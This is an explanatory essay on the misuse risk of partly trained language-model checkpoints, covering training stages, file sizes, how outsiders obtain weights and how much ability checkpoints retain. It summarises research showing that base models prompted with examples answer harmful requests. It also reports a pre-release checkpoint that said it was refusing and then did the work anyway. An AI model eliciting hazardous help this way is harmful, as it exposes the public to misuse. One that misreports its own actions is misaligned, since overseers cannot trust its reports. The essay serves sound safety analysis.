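# Misuse risk from partially trained AI model checkpoints

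## What is a training checkpoint, and who can get hold of one?

A training checkpoint is a copy of an AI model that its developer saves partway through training. It consists mainly of weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own computers and change it. Developers of large language models may save thousands of checkpoints during a single run, mostly so they can resume training after a crash. A checkpoint is intermediate if training continued after it was saved. The final model is the version the developer deploys or releases after training.

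A checkpoint's misuse risk is the risk that someone who obtains it will use it to do harm, for instance to get help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Researchers have studied this risk at length for finished models but very little for partly trained ones. Most conclusions about checkpoints therefore have to be inferred from related research on how models acquire abilities, how readily further training changes them, and what happens after a developer releases a finished model's weights.

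### The stages of training

A language model starts as a network of random weights. The training program feeds it text in tokens, units about as long as a short word. At each position the model gives every possible next token a probability, and the program then adjusts all the weights slightly, so that the token that actually came next would have scored higher. One round of this on one batch of text is a step. The loss measures how badly the model predicts. For N tokens it is

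loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(actual token | the tokens before it)

Perfect prediction would give a loss of zero. A loss of 0.88 means that the model gives the actual next token a geometric average probability of about 41% (e^−0.88 ≈ 0.41). Losses are comparable only when measured on the same text, because some text is harder to predict.

*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report by the Institute of Foundation Models at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documents the training of six models in unusual detail. The largest has 379 billion parameters, or weights. Pretraining came first and took most of the computation. The model learned to predict 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific literature, in 450,000 steps of about 34 million tokens each. This stage gives a model most of its knowledge and its general command of language.

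Mid-training continued the same prediction task on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen data. This data had more long documents, reasoning, code and instruction following, as well as records of AI agents carrying out tasks. The developers also used this stage to increase how much text the model can take in at once, from about 8,000 tokens to more than 500,000.

Annealing means lowering the learning rate, the size of each training update, towards zero near the end of a stage. Smaller updates let the weights settle into a good solution instead of jumping around it. For the largest K2-Horizon model, the developers held the learning rate at its peak throughout pretraining, then lowered it steadily to a tenth of the peak over the first 1.1 trillion tokens of mid-training. Every checkpoint from that model's pretraining is therefore un-annealed.

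Post-training turns the text predictor into something people can use. The K2-Horizon team trained five copies of the model separately by reinforcement learning (trial and error with automatic scoring) on tasks such as search and tool use, merged the copies into one, and finished with fine-tuning, which is further training of existing weights on a small dataset for a chosen purpose. Developers usually also teach a model to refuse some requests during post-training. This stage is short, and took the K2-Horizon team about 13 days. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports about 9 days for a 32-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI, compared with 47 for everything before post-training.

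The stages of training overlap more than their names suggest. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a model whose mid-training took place inside its 17 trillion tokens of pretraining, as a gradual shift towards code, mathematics and science. Ettinger and colleagues put instructions and worked reasoning into mid-training to prepare the model for later training. A model with no post-training may therefore already follow instructions to some degree, though this is an inference from its training data. A final model can also become an intermediate checkpoint after its release, as Olmo 3 Think 32B did when the team ran another 21 days of reinforcement learning and released the result as Olmo 3.1.

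### Why developers save so many copies

Large training runs crash often. According to *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), Meta had 466 interruptions during 54 days of training Llama 3, or one every 2.8 hours on average, and 419 of them were unexpected failures. Without a saved copy of the model, each interruption would have sent the run back to the beginning.

Saving too rarely wastes work after a crash, and saving too often slows the run. Engineers often settle the interval with the Young–Daly formula:

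best interval ≈ √(2 × time lost per save × average time between failures)

At the Llama 3 rate, and assuming each save takes half a minute, the formula gives about 13 minutes between saves. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula to Apertus, a Swiss model with 70 billion parameters, and arrives at one checkpoint every 250 steps.

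The *K2-Horizon* team also saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps, or every 8.4 billion tokens for the largest model. That comes to some 1,800 checkpoints over all of pretraining. The team deleted most of them during the run but usually kept one every 5,000 steps for evaluation, so about 90 checkpoints from different stages of training would have remained at the end of pretraining. A scheduled job copied completed checkpoints to Amazon's cloud storage.

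Apart from hardware problems, developers also keep older checkpoints because the loss sometimes jumps for no obvious reason. Near step 199,555 of the first phase of that run, it rose from about 0.9 to about 18. The engineers reloaded the checkpoint from step 199,500, but the spike came back at nearly the same place in most of the replays. The run got past it only when they went back to step 196,000. The team went back further than the latest checkpoint 40 times, once by 4,217 steps, and a developer who keeps only the newest copy can't do that.

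Developers can also choose among checkpoints or combine them. Ettinger and colleagues ran the mid-training of their 32-billion-parameter model twice in parallel, merged the resulting weights and tested the candidates before picking one. The K2-Horizon team started mid-training from an average of four late pretraining checkpoints, which has some of the effect of annealing. Researchers want the whole series so they can see when an ability appears and what the model was training on at the time. Both teams published their intermediate checkpoints for study, including 380 across the six K2-Horizon models.

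### What is in the file

A full checkpoint holds the model's weights and the optimiser state. An outsider needs only the weights to run the model, because the optimiser state only helps to resume training. The optimiser is the rule that turns prediction errors into changes to the weights. The usual one, Adam, keeps two running averages for every weight: m, the average of recent corrections, and v, the average of their squares. It changes each weight by roughly the learning rate times m/√v, so a weight moves steadily if its corrections are consistent and barely moves if they are erratic. Training programs also keep a master copy of the weights at full precision, because rounding would otherwise erase many small updates. A full checkpoint also records the position in the training data and the learning-rate schedule, according to *FastPersist* (2024), but these take up little space.

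Han and colleagues count 2 bytes per parameter for the weights and 12 for the optimiser state, including the master copy of the weights. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the sizes are as follows.

| Part of the checkpoint | Bytes per parameter | Size at 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, as used to run the model | 2 | 140 GB |
| Master copy at full precision | 4 | 280 GB |
| Adam's average of corrections | 4 | 280 GB |
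| Adam's average of squared corrections | 4 | 280 GB |
| Full checkpoint | 14 | 980 GB |

The optimiser state takes up 840 GB, six times as much as the weights. The survey *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) gives the same total of 980 GB for a model of this size. The size of the optimiser state depends on the training recipe. Storing Adam's two averages at half the precision, as in the memory comparison in *M+Adam* (2026), reduces it to 560 GB. The figure for the weights depends less on the recipe. The final weights of the largest K2-Horizon model, for example, take up 758 GB for 379 billion parameters, or two bytes each.

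For misuse, the size of the weights alone matters most, since 140 GB fits on a pocket drive. Not having the optimiser state might still hinder someone who wants to continue the training. *LLMTailor* (2026) warns that a run resumed without it can suffer large spikes or noisy updates. But the K2-Horizon developers deliberately discarded the optimiser state and began the second phase of pretraining from the weights alone, raising the learning rate gradually over 1,000 steps and training on another 8 trillion tokens. Adam's averages held little history anyway, since at the settings they used, m covers about the last 10 steps and v about the last 20. This was one run by a well-equipped team, so it doesn't show what an amateur could manage. Still, people who fine-tune downloaded models also normally start from the weights alone, so a missing optimiser state looks like more of an inconvenience than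 a safeguard.

### Three kinds of partly trained model

It matters a good deal when during training the developer saved the copy. The American company Arcee AI, for example, has published versions of its model Trinity Large from three points in the training run. Sirovatka and colleagues describe the model, which has about 400 billion parameters.

Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-TrueBase* is a pretraining checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through pretraining. It had trained on 10 trillion of the eventual 17 trillion tokens, with no annealing and no instruction data. According to Sirovatka and colleagues' data schedule, the first shift towards code and mathematics came at about 11 trillion tokens, after this copy was saved. Nobody has trained such a model to refuse anything, so there are no refusals to remove. The risk depends on whether it has learned enough to help with anything dangerous,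 and on how much more training would supply what is missing.

A base model has finished pretraining but has had no post-training. One example is Trinity-Large-Base, which has been trained on all 17 trillion tokens and annealed. It probably holds most of the final model's knowledge, but it was trained mainly to continue text, so it is awkward to question. The misuse risk depends on how much of that knowledge a person can extract with careful prompting or a little fine-tuning.

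A partly post-trained checkpoint comes from late in training, when the model already answers questions but its safeguards may be incomplete. Arcee AI describes Trinity-Large-Preview as "lightly post-trained" and still undergoing reinforcement learning. The page for the Allen Institute for AI's *Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct* also offers a few checkpoints from late in post-training. Such a model already has the knowledge and follows instructions, so the risk depends on whether it had learned to refuse harmful requests when the checkpoint was saved. That depends on the order in which the developer trains these behaviors. If refusals come last, a slightly earlier checkpoint could be about as useful to a misuser as a helpful-only version, which developers train to follow instructions without refusing and usually keep for testing. This too is an inference, and the answer will differ between developers.

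### How an outsider comes to hold a checkpoint

There are four main routes:

- The developer publishes it, as with the Allen Institute for AI's *Olmo 3 1125 32B*, where anyone can load a chosen step of pretraining or mid-training by name.
- The developer gives an early version to testers or customers before release, though they hold a checkpoint only if they receive the weights themselves and not just access through the developer's servers.
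- Someone with legitimate access, such as an employee or a tester, leaks it.
- An intruder steals it from the developer or from a company that handles models for others, such as Fireworks AI, where attackers reached "partially created" models in a breach disclosed in October 2026, according to UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026).

The risk of an outsider having a checkpoint depends on what it is compared with. Comparing it with the final model from the same training run shows how much of the danger was already present when the developer saved the checkpoint, and so how early in training protection needs to begin. Comparing it with the models and tools anyone can already get shows how much risk it adds, which is called its marginal risk.

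Comparing a checkpoint with its own final model can give a different picture of its risk than comparing it with publicly available models. A late K2-Horizon checkpoint may be nearly as capable as the final model yet add almost no risk, because the final model is open-weight, meaning that anyone may download its weights. A partly trained copy of a leading company's unreleased model may be much less capable than its final version but more capable than any model on public sites. The supply of public models also keeps growing, since nobody can recall released weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the spread of risk from released weights as irreversible and their safeguards as relatively easy to remove. A stolen checkpoint's marginal risk should therefore shrink as better open-weight models appear, while the gap between the checkpoint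 and its own final model stays the same unless someone trains the checkpoint further.

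## How much of the final model's ability does a checkpoint already have?

The gap between a checkpoint and the final model depends on the ability. A checkpoint saved halfway through pretraining should predict text almost as well as the finished base model, and by the end of pretraining a model has most of the finished base model's exam-style knowledge. At that point it is still well behind in mathematics and programming, and even further behind in working through long problems, because developers now leave much of the training for these skills until late.

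### What the loss predicts

The best-known formula for how loss falls with scale comes from a 2022 study by Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained over 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. Researchers call it the Chinchilla scaling law, after the model the team then built.

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss at the end of pretraining, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and training data, since text is never fully predictable. A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from its limited training data. A and B set the scale of these two terms, and the exponents a and b set how fast they shrink as N and D grow.

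In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered 240 of the original data points from a published chart and found that the original coefficients fitted them poorly. Hoffmann's team had rounded the coefficients, and their fitting program had stopped too early. The new fit gives E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, a = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and b = 0.3658.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. Throughout the run, the size penalty stays at 482.01/(70 billion)^0.3478, or about 0.0815, and only the data penalty changes.

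| Share of the run | Tokens | Data penalty | Loss | Size of a fully trained model with the same loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 trillion | 0.0733 | 1.972 | 21 billion parameters |
| 50% | 7.5 trillion | 0.0407 | 1.939 | 52 billion parameters |
| 100% | 15 trillion | 0.0316 | 1.930 | 70 billion parameters |

The half-trained copy's loss is only 0.009 higher than the finished model's. It gives the actual next token a geometric average probability of 14.4%, compared with 14.5% for the finished model. Each doubling of the training data reduces the part of the loss caused by limited data by about 22%, so each doubling helps less than the one before. Even the 10% copy has trained on slightly more text than Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter.

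The last column of the table gives the size of model that, according to the formula, would reach the same loss after all 15 trillion tokens. By that measure, a gap of 0.009 is equivalent to 18 billion parameters, which makes it look less trivial. The result also holds with the original coefficients, which put the half-trained copy's loss 0.016 above the finished model's and the 10% copy's 0.067 above it.

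These figures are extrapolated well beyond the data. The formula was fitted to models with up to about 16 billion parameters and 500 billion training tokens, and the example uses 30 times that many tokens. *Skaling* (2026) compares several scaling formulas outside the range to which they were fitted. The Chinchilla formula's error was three to seven times as large on the most distant models as on those inside the range. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, shows that ordinary choices about training and curve fitting can lead to quite different conclusions. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) is more reassuring, but it confirms the advice on how to split a computing budget between model size and data, rather than predictions of the loss late in a very long run.

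The formula also leaves out most of what happens late in development. It describes runs that ended at D tokens and whose learning rate decayed on a schedule set for that length. A checkpoint from the middle of a longer run was saved while the learning rate was still high, so its loss will be somewhat higher than the table's estimate. The formula doesn't account for post-training or for changes in the training data partway through a run.

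### Why a small gap in loss can hide a large gap on a task

The loss is an average over every token, including commas and the second halves of common phrases, which a model learns to predict early, so the differences that matter may be concentrated in a few tokens. If the whole 0.009 gap in loss fell on one token in a hundred, the half-trained model would give the right token there only about 40% of the probability that the finished model gives it. Long tasks also magnify small differences in accuracy. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time will complete a 50-step task without error 36% of the time, compared with 22% for a model that gets each step right 97% of the time.

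In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens. They saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens and tested the checkpoints on 12 sets of questions. Checkpoints with the same loss scored about the same, whatever the size of the model. Scores on trivia, reading comprehension and common sense rose steadily from the start. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, all three models stayed at the level of random guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve.

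That threshold holds only for the team's own mix of English and Chinese text and their way of splitting it into tokens, so it shouldn't be compared with the 1.93 in the worked example. Other models can also go from no ability on a task to some after a slight drop in loss, and tests on earlier checkpoints may not predict the change.

Not everyone accepts that such jumps are real. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called abilities "emergent" if larger models have them, smaller ones lack them, and nobody could predict them by extrapolating from the smaller models. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the models improve gradually and the jumps come from the scoring, because exact marking gives no credit for an answer that is nearly right. If an answer is ten tokens long and a model's chance of getting each token right rises from 50% to 80% to 95%,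 its chance of getting the whole answer right rises from 0.1% to 11% to 60%.

Du and colleagues tested this objection on MMLU and its Chinese counterpart. They rescored their checkpoints by the probability each one gave to the correct option, a measure with no cut-off, and found that scores still stayed flat before rising. The results on a second smooth measure were less clear because it also improved before the threshold, but they argue that such improvement doesn't always mean the model is getting better at the task.

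Other evidence supports the critics. Ettinger and colleagues judge their small trial models by the probability each model assigns to the right answer, because accuracy on many tests stays at chance at that scale. Averages over many tests can also be quite predictable. *Introducing Olmicro*, published by the Allen Institute for AI in November 2026, describes a family of five small models trained with one recipe. A trend line through the four smallest predicted the largest model's average score of 56.5 to within 0.3 points.

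For misuse, I think the practical difference between the two sides is smaller than it looks, or at least the evidence points that way.

Someone following a model's instructions needs every step to be right, so a small improvement in the accuracy of each step can make a useless model useful. But if the critics are right, a developer who tracks a measure that improves smoothly will have some warning.

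Abilities seem to appear in a fairly regular order. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, tested checkpoints of open models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters on 91 simple tasks, covering up to the first trillion tokens of training. The models learned to copy first, then to perform simple operations on words and extract facts from a passage. Logic and simple world knowledge came later, and multi-step arithmetic later still. The rank correlation between two models' orders averaged 0.81, where 1 would mean an identical order. However, the order is regular only if an ability counts as present once the model reaches a fixed accuracy, not if the threshold is a share of the model's own best score.

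In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) studied over 1,400 checkpoints from three architectures and found that the models' predictions of single words go through the same phases during training. Early on, the predictions mostly track how common each word is. Later they track which word tends to follow the previous one, and then which word tends to follow longer and longer sequences.

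Some of these changes come extremely early in training. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes a study in which Olsson and colleagues examined 34 models. Every model with more than one layer abruptly got better at picking up patterns from its input text after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. In a run of 15 trillion tokens, that would fall within the first 0.04%.

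All of this work used fairly small models and harmless tasks. A checkpoint from halfway through a large run is very probably past the thresholds these researchers found. No one knows whether dangerous abilities have such thresholds or, if they do, where they lie.

### What annealing and mid-training add

A checkpoint saved before annealing contains much of what the model has learned, but noise in its weights lowers its scores. Annealing, a short period of training with smaller updates, removes a lot of this noise. Anyone who tests the checkpoint as saved will therefore underestimate its potential.

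Developers usually anneal on better data than they used before, so published scores combine the effect of the better data with the effect of lowering the learning rate. Ettinger and colleagues report scores for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 at the end of each stage before post-training.

| Group of tests | End of pretraining | After mid-training | After long-context training |
|---|---|---|---|
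| Mathematics | 48.4 | 69.7 | 61.4 |
| Code | 29.8 | 39.7 | 39.7 |
| Science, multiple choice | 72.3 | 75.6 | 74.3 |
| Other subjects, multiple choice | 80.6 | 85.7 | 85.6 |
| General questions | 76.1 | 79.4 | 79.7 |

Mid-training consisted of two runs of 100 billion tokens each, together less than 4% of the 5.5 trillion used before it. It raised the larger model's scores by 21 points in mathematics and 10 in code, but only 3 in science. The 7-billion-parameter version gained more in both mathematics, from 23.5 to 59.8, and code, from 19.8 to 31.9. The larger model then lost 8 points in mathematics when the team trained it to handle longer documents, so the latest checkpoint isn't always the most capable.

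The same report gives scores for two models close to the worked example, each with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. The formula predicts that both are within 0.003 of their final loss at about 12 trillion tokens. Yet over the remaining tokens, K2-V2, an open model from the LLM360 project, improved from 46.1 to 72.8 in mathematics, while its science score barely changed, from 75.6 to 75.7. Apertus improved from 34.2 to 40.6 in mathematics and from 68.6 to 70.5 in science. The formula doesn't predict gains like K2-V2's because it treats all tokens alike.

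An experiment by the Olmo team partly separates the effect of annealing from the effect of the data. The team annealed copies of one of its smaller models for 100 billion tokens on different mixtures. The copy annealed on a mixture with no mathematics, code or worked reasoning scored 27.5 in mathematics and 11.9 in code. The copy annealed on a mixture heavy in those subjects scored 60.8 and 35.6, but 4 points lower in science. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 finished pretraining at 23.5 in mathematics and 19.8 in code, though this is a rough comparison because the experiments started from earlier checkpoints. Annealing alone seems to add a few points at most on these tests, and the big gains in mathematics and code seem to come from the data.

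Those gains also partly reflect the choice of tests. Developers choose mid-training data by how much it improves their benchmark scores, so those benchmarks overstate the improvement. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports results on tests that the Olmo 3 team had kept aside during development. Mid-training still raised the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 from 15.7 to 23.8 on the held-out mathematics test, but this gain of 8 points compares with 36 on the main mathematics tests. Held-out scores also rose from 6.3 to 17.8 in programming and from 48.6 to 65.9 on a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

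The share of training completed is a poor guide when comparing different models. Merrill and colleagues' model, Olmo Hybrid, has a more efficient design and matched Olmo 3's MMLU score with 49% fewer training tokens. A half-trained copy of a newer model can therefore equal an older one that has finished pretraining.

The test closest to misuse is *How2Everything* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2026), which asked models to write step-by-step procedures for 7,000 ordinary goals, such as cooking a dish or selling a share in a flat. An answer counted as valid only if it had no error or omission that would stop it from working. Across models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, scores rose clearly with model size and stage of training. A language model marked the answers, and its marks matched those of human annotators about 80% of the time. If harmful instructions follow the same pattern, an earlier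 checkpoint would produce workable ones less often than a later one. However, the pattern found for ordinary tasks may not hold for laboratory work or hacking.

### When models acquire specialised and hazardous knowledge

The scores by stage suggest that a model picks up most of its factual knowledge during pretraining. On the Olmo team's science tests, which include two sets of medical exam questions, overall scores moved by about 3 points during mid-training for Olmo 3 and hardly at all for K2-V2. Common facts seem to accumulate steadily during pretraining. In experiments by Du and colleagues, trivia scores rose smoothly as the loss fell, with no threshold. Since a halfway checkpoint's loss is so close to the final loss, it probably knows most of the common facts the finished base model knows.

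It is harder to say when during training a model learns rare facts. A model can learn a specialist detail only from text that contains or implies it, so the timing depends on when and how often that text appears. Kendiukhov describes research on models that learn new facts during continued pretraining. The model first forms a rough, unstable internal circuit for retrieving a fact and then refines it, and it learns more efficiently when the fact relates to something it already knows. If the same holds in ordinary pretraining, later checkpoints should absorb specialist material more easily than early ones. If a developer shifts towards scientific text late in the run, as Arcee AI did with Trinity Large, earlier checkpoints should also know less science.

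The usual test of hazardous knowledge is WMDP (Li and colleagues, 2024). According to *ICCU* (2026), it has 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry, and its material overlaps substantially with ordinary pretraining text. *SHRED* (2026) reports that many of the questions rely on knowledge from outside the collection of hazardous documents that accompanies the test. Because this knowledge is so widely scattered, a model probably acquires it gradually during pretraining, along with the rest of its scientific knowledge, unless the developer has filtered the training data.

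No published study seems to have run WMDP or a similar test on a series of pretraining checkpoints, though an appendix somewhere could easily include such scores. The materials for such a study are freely available. Ai2 released 1,707 intermediate checkpoints with Olmicro alone, and the larger Olmo 3 and K2-Horizon models also have public checkpoints. Multiple-choice scores would still be weak evidence of whether a model could help someone carry out an attack. For now, any estimate of how much hazardous knowledge a halfway checkpoint holds has to rely on how models acquire ordinary science knowledge during training.

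### The growing gap between the base model and the final model

The comparisons so far have been with a finished base model. A checkpoint falls further short of the final model, and the gap has grown as developers have put more effort into reinforcement learning. In *Olmo 3: America's truly open reasoning models* (2025), Nathan Lambert, one of the Olmo 3 researchers, described 2025 as the year the entire industry rebuilt its training around reasoning. Practice on problems with checkable answers teaches a model to work at length, notice mistakes and try another approach, skills that text prediction alone teaches only weakly.

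Scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, show the change between generations of open models. Ettinger and colleagues tested the base and final versions of these four models.

| Model | Base model | Final model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 32B | 31.0 | 49.2 | 18 |
| Apertus 70B | 17.4 | 36.2 | 19 |
| K2-V2 70B | 50.2 | 94.5 | 44 |
| Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | 43.8 | 96.2 | 52 |

The base and final scores come from different test set-ups, so the gains are approximate. Even so, they differ greatly between OLMo 2 and Olmo 3.1, which come from the same institute and have the same number of parameters. On MMLU, which depends more on knowledge, OLMo 2 gained only 2 points after the base stage and Olmo 3.1 gained about 10. Reinforcement learning doesn't account for all of Olmo 3.1's gains. The team trained Olmo 3 first to imitate long written-out reasoning, then to prefer better answers to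 worse ones, and finally with reinforcement learning, and they report gains at each step.

The shift also shows in how much computing each stage uses. Training the 32-billion-parameter base model took roughly 43,000 GPU-days, based on the numbers of chips and days that Ettinger and colleagues report. One GPU-day is one chip running for a day. The 21 extra days of reinforcement learning that produced Olmo 3.1 Think used 224 chips, or about 4,700 GPU-days. That is 11% of the base model's total, on top of the post-training the team had already done. Leading companies rarely publish how they divide their computing between stages, so the share that goes to post-training in their models is uncertain.

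The more of a project's computing goes to reinforcement learning, the less of the total work a copy from the end of pretraining contains. That copy reflects 98% of the computing if post-training takes 2%, but only half if post-training takes half. In the second case, it also lacks most of the practice in long reasoning and tool use that makes the final model good at extended tasks. As reinforcement learning's share grows, copies from partway through it become more valuable to a thief.

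Developers have also begun to move some of this training earlier, which narrows the gap a little. When Ettinger and colleagues added instructions and worked reasoning to a trial mid-training mixture, the base model's mathematics score rose from 43.1 to 48.7. A gap in computing also isn't always a lasting gap in ability, because a little further training may close some of it. Reinforcement learning applied directly to the largest Olmicro base model, which has just 2.7 billion parameters, raised its score on a 500-problem version of MATH from 37.4% to 77.3%, according to oaoage's *Ai2 の Olmicro* (2026).

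## What can a checkpoint do when it is run without more training?

A checkpoint from pretraining has broad knowledge and no trained refusals, but it is awkward to use. A checkpoint from late in post-training may work almost as well as the final model and refuse less often. Researchers have tested finished base models and nearly finished commercial models for misuse, but apparently not checkpoints from the middle of pretraining, so conclusions about those checkpoints are inferred from tests of later versions.

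### How a base model answers questions

A base model continues text, so if the prompt is a question, the model produces whatever would probably come next in a document containing that question. That might be an answer on a forum, but it would be another question in an exam paper. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) reports that the model usually repeats the question, makes up more questions, adds background, or gives an answer that isn't much help.

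A base model can still produce a refusal if a refusal looks like the natural continuation of the prompt. Newer base models may do this more often than older ones because recent web text contains many conversations with chatbots, though this is a guess based on the training data. The model is imitating a document when it refuses, so a different prompt will get a different continuation.

Examples in the prompt make a base model much easier to use. If the prompt contains a few questions with good answers, the most likely continuation of the next question is another good answer. Researchers call this in-context learning, and it doesn't change the model's weights.

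Lin and colleagues tested how much post-training had changed the models of 2023. They took answers that the chat version of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, had given to 1,000 requests, and checked how highly the base model ranked each token given the same preceding text. The chat model's token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. Most of the other tokens were stylistic, such as greetings, linking words, disclaimers and the openings of refusals. The base model would also have picked most of the words that carried the facts.

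This comparison makes the base model look better than it is, because the base model always starts from text that the chat model has already written. In a 200-token answer, the chat model's choice would be outside the base model's top three at about 16 points, and a wrong choice at any of them could ruin the rest of the answer.

In the team's second experiment, the base model wrote its own answers. Its prompt contained a short description of a helpful assistant and three example answers, about 1,000 tokens in all. GPT-4 and ChatGPT scored the answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities. The results for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 were as follows:

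| Version | Helpfulness | Factual accuracy | Safety | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, asked directly | 3.70 | 3.78 | 1.50 | 3.33 |
| Base model with three examples | 4.72 | 4.65 | 4.96 | 4.74 |
| Chat version | 4.50 | 4.54 | 5.00 | 4.67 |

The base model with examples did slightly better than the version Meta had post-trained. The safety column also shows that a base model has little caution of its own. The model's safety score rose from 1.50 to 4.96 because the prompt described a responsible assistant, and whoever holds the weights writes the prompt.

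Base models can also be prompted to answer harmful requests. *Unveiling the Misuse Potential of Base Large Language Models via In-Context Learning* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested five base models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on 240 harmful requests. With examples in the prompt, the models' answers averaged 3.8 to 4.3 out of 5 for risk, compared with 3.0 to 3.9 for versions fine-tuned to be harmful. GPT-4 scored the answers on qualities such as relevance and detail, and nobody checked whether they would have worked, so the scores show only that the answers looked useful.

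Both experiments used models from 2023 and requests that could be answered in a page of text. Lin and colleagues said that coding, mathematics and acting as an agent might still need further training. This caveat matters more now because the final versions of recent models depend much more on reinforcement learning than Llama 2's chat version did.

The best public evidence of what a checkpoint from the middle of pretraining can do is a set of ordinary test scores. Arcee AI tested Trinity-Large-TrueBase, which was saved after 10 trillion of 17 trillion training tokens, mostly with examples in the prompt. It scored 78% on the MMLU exam, 80% on the GSM8K word problems, and 27% on a harder set of mathematics problems. It scored 41% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions on which guessing would score 25%. Arcee AI also warns of "raw or unstable behaviors".

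The copy can also take in only about 8,000 tokens at once, too few for a long task that requires keeping its record in context. Its 398 billion parameters take up about 800 GB at two bytes each, so it needs several data-centre chips to run at full precision. Lin and colleagues ran their largest models compressed to a quarter of that precision. Doing the same with Trinity would reduce it to about 200 GB, still far more than an ordinary computer can handle.

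### Ability, willingness and reliability

An early version of a model can differ from the released one in ability (the best it can do on a task), willingness (how often it goes along with a harmful request) and reliability (how often it gets through a long task without losing track). A single test score often combines these. In the Llama 2 results, the safety score alone accounts for more than 40% of the gap in average score between the chat version and the base model when the base model is asked directly, although the safety score doesn't measure how much either model knows.

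Developers have compared models before and after safety training for several years. The system card in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared answers from GPT-4-early, which had been trained to follow instructions, with answers from GPT-4-launch, which had also had safety training. OpenAI concluded that its safety work prevented certain kinds of misuse but remained "brittle in some cases". These comparisons mainly show a change in the model's willingness to answer, and give little evidence of whether the launch version had lost any of the underlying ability.

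Newer tests better separate a model's ability from its refusals, because testers can score a version that doesn't refuse. For its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, had access in 2026 to OpenAI's launch candidate and to a version of the same checkpoint without trained refusals. On one biosecurity task, the launch candidate refused outright, while the version without refusals scored higher than any model SecureBio had tested before. The solution it found was already known and would be inconvenient to use in practice. Still, both versions came from the same checkpoint, so the refusal hid the ability without removing it.

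Anthropic found much the same in a simulation of political influence campaigns on social media. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, the helpful-only version had median scores of 23.5 out of 32 for a campaign to discourage voting and 26.0 for one to inflame social divisions. The released version refused both. Two months later, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that its helpful-only version was more capable than Opus 5 on this test.

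Refusals can also distort measurements of ability, because a model that knows a subject very well can still get a low overall score by refusing questions. In April 2026 SecureBio tested two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.5. The later one beat human experts on all four of SecureBio's knowledge tests, but it refused so many of the protein-design tasks that its ability on them was hard to judge. Sometimes it said it was refusing and then did part or all of the work anyway. An older model, Claude Opus 4, refused over 90% of the questions on one test of knowledge about human pathogens, yet scored higher than the GPT-5.5 checkpoint on the few it answered.

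Released models also vary in how often they refuse harmful requests. Opus 5 refused 89% of malicious requests in a coding test run without the extra safeguards Anthropic adds in deployment. SecureBio found that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts after its limited release, while the best models refused over 90%. Refusal rates differed by more than 90 percentage points across the 52 models in SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*. If the released version of a model refuses few harmful requests, a thief gains little extra compliance by taking an earlier copy.

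Reliability is harder to measure because the tests take so long. Anthropic asked both an early snapshot of Opus 5 and its stronger model, Mythos 5, to plan a protein-design campaign over 24 hours and deliver 30 designs. Mythos 5 delivered all 30, ranked and checked. One run of the Opus 5 snapshot dropped one of the main goals and delivered 17 unranked designs. The other delivered nothing and produced no output for the last eight hours. The two models had scored about the same on Anthropic's shorter biology tests. Three runs are too few for a firm conclusion, and because they compare two different models, the failures may have little to do with the snapshot being early. But they show that short tests can miss large differences in what models get done in a day.

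An early version of a model can be more capable than the released one. According to *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi's commentary on the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, the early version that the evaluator METR received "was stronger on AI R&D capabilities than the released model". Developers' reports often make such differences hard to see. For Opus 5's biology tests, Anthropic ran several snapshots and a helpful-only version, then published only the highest score on each test. That is sensible for estimating the worst case, but readers can't tell how dangerous the earlier snapshots were.

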